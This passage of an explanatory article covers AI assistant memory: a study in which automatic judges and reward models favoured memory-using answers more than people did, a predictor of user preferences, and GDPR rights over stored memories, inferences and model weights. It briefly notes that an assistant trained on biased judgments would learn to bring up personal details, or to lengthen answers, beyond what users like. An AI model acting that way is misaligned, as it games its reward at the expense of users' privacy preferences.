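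The more worrying finding for developers is that automatic judges favoured answers with memory more than people did. On the comparisons where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, chose it 81.1% of the time when it could read the memories. An assistant trained on such judgments would learn to bring up personal details more often than its users like. Evaluations that reward a model for showing it has remembered something may have the same bias.

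The researchers then trained a predictor on the users' own choices. A language model read batches of examples and proposed reasons why people had preferred one answer, which came to 12 features in one run. The predictor combines them as

P(user prefers the answer with memory) = σ(b + w · x)

where x lists how the two answers differ on each feature, w contains the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Tested on people it hadn't learned from, it was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the GPT-5.2 judge and 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memory.

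The predictor's two largest weights were for headings and length, which have nothing to do with memory. People tended to prefer the personalised answer when it had more headings and when it was longer. The next largest weights were for whether the memories were relevant and whether they justified the answer's assumptions about the user. Features of the writing alone gave 67.0% accuracy, and adding the features about memory raised this by about six points. A company that trained an assistant with this predictor might get longer answers with more headings as well as better judgement about memory.

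It would also learn what most people prefer, which may differ from what Ana wants. The paper cautions that a predicted preference is not consent to keep or use someone's information.

### Rights under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, whatever controls a product offers. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Dash and colleagues labelled only 28% of the ChatGPT memories as personal data, but they judged the text of each entry by itself. A memory attached to Ana's account relates to her even if its text is only "Eats fish", so practically all of these entries would count as personal data under the GDPR.

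| Right | What Ana can ask a company to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give her a copy of the personal data it holds about her | The company has a month to answer, and can extend this by two |
| Correction | Fix inaccurate data and complete incomplete data | Covers entries that are wrong, but not true ones used at a bad moment |
| Erasure | Delete data it no longer needs, or that it kept only with consent she has withdrawn | Exceptions include legal obligations and legal claims |
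| Portability | Hand over data she provided, in a format that a program can read | Applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract |

Ana can presumably see what an assistant has inferred about her, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. But she can't necessarily take those inferences with her. European regulators' guidance on portability includes data that a service observes about its users but excludes what it infers from them. The import prompts that Anthropic and Google offer go further than the law, since the old assistant may include its own conclusions in what it exports.

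The right of access also covers more than a memory page may show. A summary on that page can leave things out to be readable, whereas an access request is for the data itself. The ChatGPT audit was possible only because 80 people had used this right.

### When the data is in the weights

The GDPR's definition of personal data makes no exception for information stored as numbers, but it is hard to decide whether a particular set of weights contains information about a particular person. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, and that people's GDPR rights therefore apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

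The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of someone extracting people's data from it or getting that data through ordinary questions. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

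The opinion has a simpler rule for models designed to provide personal data about the people whose data trained them. Such models aren't anonymous. One of the Board's examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of somebody's voice to imitate it. A per-user adapter fits this description well, because its purpose is to make the model act on what one person has said. Li's per-user adapters could reproduce nearly all of their users' facts. Ana's rights would then cover her adapter as they cover her text entries, but the only request the company could easily meet would be to erase the whole adapter.

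The base model may also produce false statements about people who have never used it. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would also have blocked all other information about them. In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of a man after ChatGPT had falsely said he murdered two of his children. The story included his real home town and number of children. ChatGPT later began searching the web to answer such questions and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

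A memory page would not have solved either case. If the public figure used ChatGPT, they could save their correct date of birth, and their own assistant would get it right. Other users would still get the wrong date, because the correction would be in one user's external memory and the error is in weights that all users share. A web search can give any user the right date without fixing the weights, but only when the assistant runs one and finds a reliable page.

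The Board's opinion guides national regulators, who decide about each particular model, but it doesn't bind the courts. The GDPR doesn't specify how a company should correct a fact in a model's weights, or whether filtering the output is enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rule for one situation, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A developer that found especially sensitive data in a model, such as data about health or religion, despite having tried to keep it out, would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead stop the model from revealing the data in its answers. This remedy would be much like the blocking that noyb considered inadequate for a date of birth. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the change.
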